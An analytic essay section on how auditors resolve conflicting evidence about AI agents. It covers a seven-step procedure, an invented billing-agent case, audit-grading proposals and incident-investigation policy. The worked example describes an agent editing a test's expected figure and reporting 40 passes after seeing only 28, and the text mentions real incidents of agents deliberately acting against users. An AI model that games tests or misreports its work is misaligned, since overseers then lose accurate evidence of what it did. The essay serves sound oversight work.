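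These preferences respond to different dangers, so they conflict less than they seem to. An auditor who suspects tampering should look first for a record the agent could not have altered, while one who suspects that a model recognised a test may learn more from readouts. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) does not choose among these preferences, and defines monitorability in terms of a system's "actions, outputs, and other available evidence".

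### A procedure for conflicts

When sources disagree, an auditor can proceed like this:

1. State the exact claim in dispute.
2. Preserve the records before testing anything.
3. Check the coverage, integrity and timing of each record.
4. List the explanations that would fit all the records.
5. Choose a test that would come out differently under different explanations. She can rerun the work, restart the agent several times from the same point, change one thing and see what happens, or obtain a record from an outsider.
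6. Revise the probability of each explanation.
7. Report what remains unresolved, and what people should do in the meantime.

A reviewer who lists the four explanations before spending long on the agent's own account is less likely to settle for the one the agent offers. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Hjalmar Wijk describes the AI reviewers in the Hugging Face investigation as "very credulous".

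### The failing test, step by step

In the invented test-repair run, the agent claims in its closing message that all tests now pass. This could mean that all 40 passed when the agent last ran them, or that they pass on the program it delivered. The auditor records these as separate claims. Whether the agent lied also depends on what it had seen.

The auditor copies the delivered files, the transcript and the agent's working environment, including the version of every library, and then works only on the copies. She also asks the model's developer to keep the activations, which it might otherwise delete.

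Next she checks the records. The reply to the last test command breaks off at exactly 2,000 characters, and the harness's settings show that it cuts every reply at that length before the model receives it. So the agent didn't shorten the output, and it saw only the 28 passes that she sees. According to the trace, the agent made both edits before this test run. The files' timestamps suggest that nobody changed them afterwards, but anyone with access could have reset the timestamps.

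The refund test fails on her machine, and she can think of four explanations. Running the test twice in a copy of the agent's environment would distinguish between them, once on the delivered files and once on the original files with only the two edits recorded in the trace.

| Explanation for the failing refund test | Delivered files | Original files plus the two recorded edits |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's recorded edits broke refunds | Fails | Fails |
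| Her machine has a different library version | Passes | Passes |
| Someone made a further change that isn't in the trace | Fails | Passes |
| The test fails at random | Varies | Varies |

Suppose the refund test fails 20 times out of 20 in both. A test that failed at random half the time would have about a one-in-a-million chance of failing all 20. She then undoes only the change to the rounding function, and the refund test passes. That change broke refunds. The agent made it before its last test run, so the refund test almost certainly failed in the part of the output that the harness cut off, and both versions of the claim are false.

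But the agent never received that result. The auditor searches the other 30 calls and finds no earlier sign of the failure. The agent's report of 40 passes is unsupported because it had seen only 28, but the auditor has no evidence that it knew about the refund test.

The changed figure is harder to explain. She asks an accountant for the correct invoice total, which turns out to be the original figure. So the agent was wrong to change it, but it may have honestly miscalculated. She restarts the agent 50 times from just before the edit, then another 50 times with the invoice altered so that the expected figure really is a cent too high. If the agent checks the figure before changing it, it should change it more often when it is wrong.

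Suppose the agent changes the correct figure in 22 restarts and the wrong one in 24. The difference is 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −16 to +24. This gives no sign that the agent checks, but chance could still be hiding a moderate difference. The restarts also show only what the agent tends to do, so the auditor can't be sure what happened in the original run.

She might report: "The agent's change to the rounding function broke refunds. It reported 40 passes after seeing 28. It changed a correct figure in a test, and we don't know why." The company should change the run's score to a fail, restore the figure, undo the rounding change and stop agents from editing tests without approval. It should also raise the harness's limit on output, or the next agent will have the same gap in its evidence.

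### When to stop

An auditor can stop when no feasible test would change what anyone does next. The deception probe's reading of 0.8 is still unexplained, because nobody has run the probe on comparable honest messages. But the company should take the same steps whether or not the agent meant to deceive anyone, so the auditor can report the reading as unexplained.

She would have to continue if the company were deciding whether to let this agent run its accounts unsupervised. The agent's reason for changing the figure would then matter a great deal, and investigating could be worthwhile even if deception were unlikely, as the earlier calculation of expected losses showed.

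Sometimes a test would matter but nobody can run it, for example because the developer has withdrawn the model. Rereading the same transcript probably won't help much. The auditor should report the question as open, and the company should guard against the possibility that the worse explanation is true, if that takes little effort.

Investigators may also stop too early, as soon as they find a harmless explanation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes that researchers who investigated concerning behaviour have largely found harmless explanations. This is a reason to expect one, but it still has to pass a test that it could have failed.

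### The rule in financial auditing

Financial auditors have a rule for inconsistent evidence. It appears in AS 1105, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. If evidence from one source is inconsistent with evidence from another, or the auditor doubts that some information is reliable, she should perform the procedures necessary to resolve the matter and should determine how it affects other aspects of the audit. The international standard, ISA 500, has a very similar rule.

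Both standards offer some guidance on reliability. For example, evidence from an independent outsider is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence she gets second-hand. But both standards treat a conflict as a reason to do more work, and don't let her settle it just by picking the more reliable type of source.

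Auditors of agents can easily overlook their duty to consider how a conflict affects the rest of the audit. If the billing agent claimed 40 passes on the basis of 28, it may have done the same in other runs. The harness has also cut off every long reply it has handled. The auditor should therefore check a sample of other closing messages that relied on long test outputs.

Financial auditors have an advantage because someone outside the company also records many of the facts they check. A payment, for example, appears in both the company's books and its bank's records. An agent's motive has no such independent record. But an auditor of agents can restart the agent a hundred times from the moment before it acted, which a financial auditor can't do with an employee.

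### Two proposals for auditing agents

The procedure depends on what someone chose to record long before the conflict arose. Nian and colleagues therefore allow three verdicts on whether an agent followed a rule: "complied", "violated" and "undecidable". The last applies when the records lack a field that the rule depends on.

Suppose the billing company has a rule that no agent may edit a test without a person's approval. The trace contains the edit to the expected figure, but the harness has no field for approvals. The auditor can't decide from the trace whether the agent broke the rule, and a longer trace of the same type wouldn't help. Nian and colleagues prove this as a general result. They admit that it isn't deep, but it's useful because a company can go through its rules in advance and see which ones it could never decide from its logs. The approach works only for rules that a machine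 can check. If a rule let agents correct a test only when its figure was wrong, an accountant would still have to judge whether the figure was wrong.

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade the audit itself. Their protocol gives a grade from 0 to 3 on each of three scales:

- who controls the auditor, from the audited party itself up to someone whom an outside party appoints and pays;
- how much technology the auditor shares with the audited system, such as the same family of models;
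- how well the evidence would survive tampering.

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. If the billing company pays an outside firm, the audit gets a 2 for control. It gets a 3 for shared technology because the auditor ran the tests herself and didn't rely on another AI. But her finding that the agent saw only 28 results depends on logs and settings that the company controls, so the evidence grade is 1, and so is the overall grade. Her finding that refunds fail would probably deserve a higher grade, because she tested it on her own copies.

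The lowest grade is a sensible summary if the conclusion needs every record, and it discourages auditors from hiding a weak record among strong ones. But it does not rise when records agree. Two ordinary logs kept by unconnected companies can be convincing when they match, even though either company could have altered its own. The grade also covers only independence and tampering, so Ghanem and Al-Bander require a separate statement of scope for each essential record: whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from and what was left out.

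Their model also limits how many faults additional reviewers of the same type can catch. If shared components make the agent and all of these reviewers miss the same 20% of faults, those faults will escape no matter how many such reviewers the company adds.

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit, with its own team, a second agent and the provider's logs, would reveal 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. This figure comes from a model, not from measurements. They assume a 0.90 share of common failures for the second agent and a 0.6 chance that the internal team reports what it finds. Since 10% of 60% is 6%, the result seems to follow almost directly from those two assumptions.

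### Investigations after serious incidents

On July 28, 2026, the day before its staff first visited OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal, under which companies would log incidents systematically and independent researchers would investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation in depth. METR's Frontier Risk Report from May had documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

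Investigators should find out what happened, including which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. Investigators should also find out what caused the behaviour, including whether particular training runs had rewarded it, and whether the company's planned remedies would work.

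Investigators would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models themselves to answer these questions. They would also search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. This is similar to changing one line of a prompt, but it would cost far more because it requires training a model again.

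The Hugging Face investigation fell well short of this, since its agreed scope left out how training had produced the behaviour. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but its staff had six days. Narrower inquiries are still useful because, as METR notes, they can give the public basic facts sooner.

### Cost, access and privacy

Keeping good records seems to take much less time than investigating with them. In tests by Nian and colleagues, checking each action before it ran and keeping tamper-evident records added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. A company with thousands of agents can't apply a seven-step procedure to every disagreement, so it will have to reserve the full procedure for the worst conflicts and a random sample of the others.

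Investigators' access depends mostly on the companies they are investigating. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that both companies have promised to let outside evaluators work inside them, but that the arrangement is voluntary. Anthropic's first evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic will pay and with which it already runs a joint business group. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, a separate organisation paid by the audited company gets a 2 out of 3 for control, and the joint business group is a reason to doubt that Accenture deserves even that score.

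Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a US federal agency to investigate serious AI incidents and have the power to compel documents and testimony. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes their comparison with the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records after an accident. Arnold and Llerena would limit each investigation to the incident that triggered it and protect some confidential information by law.

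Privacy, however, is a reason to limit the evidence, because agents' records contain other people's data. The billing agent's trace may include customers' invoices, and the trace of an agent that answers medical questions would contain more sensitive data. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a limit on how companies collect, keep and redact evidence. A company can reduce the conflict by hashing each entry separately. It can then black out a customer's details, and an auditor can still check that nobody changed the entries she receives in full. But she would have to trust the company, or a third party, about what the blacked-out parts contain.

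A duty to preserve records after an incident would also come too late for some evidence. In the Hugging Face case, an earlier message board had disappeared before the attack began. Only routine storage would have saved it, and that means keeping everyone's data for a while, even though nothing goes wrong in the great majority of runs.
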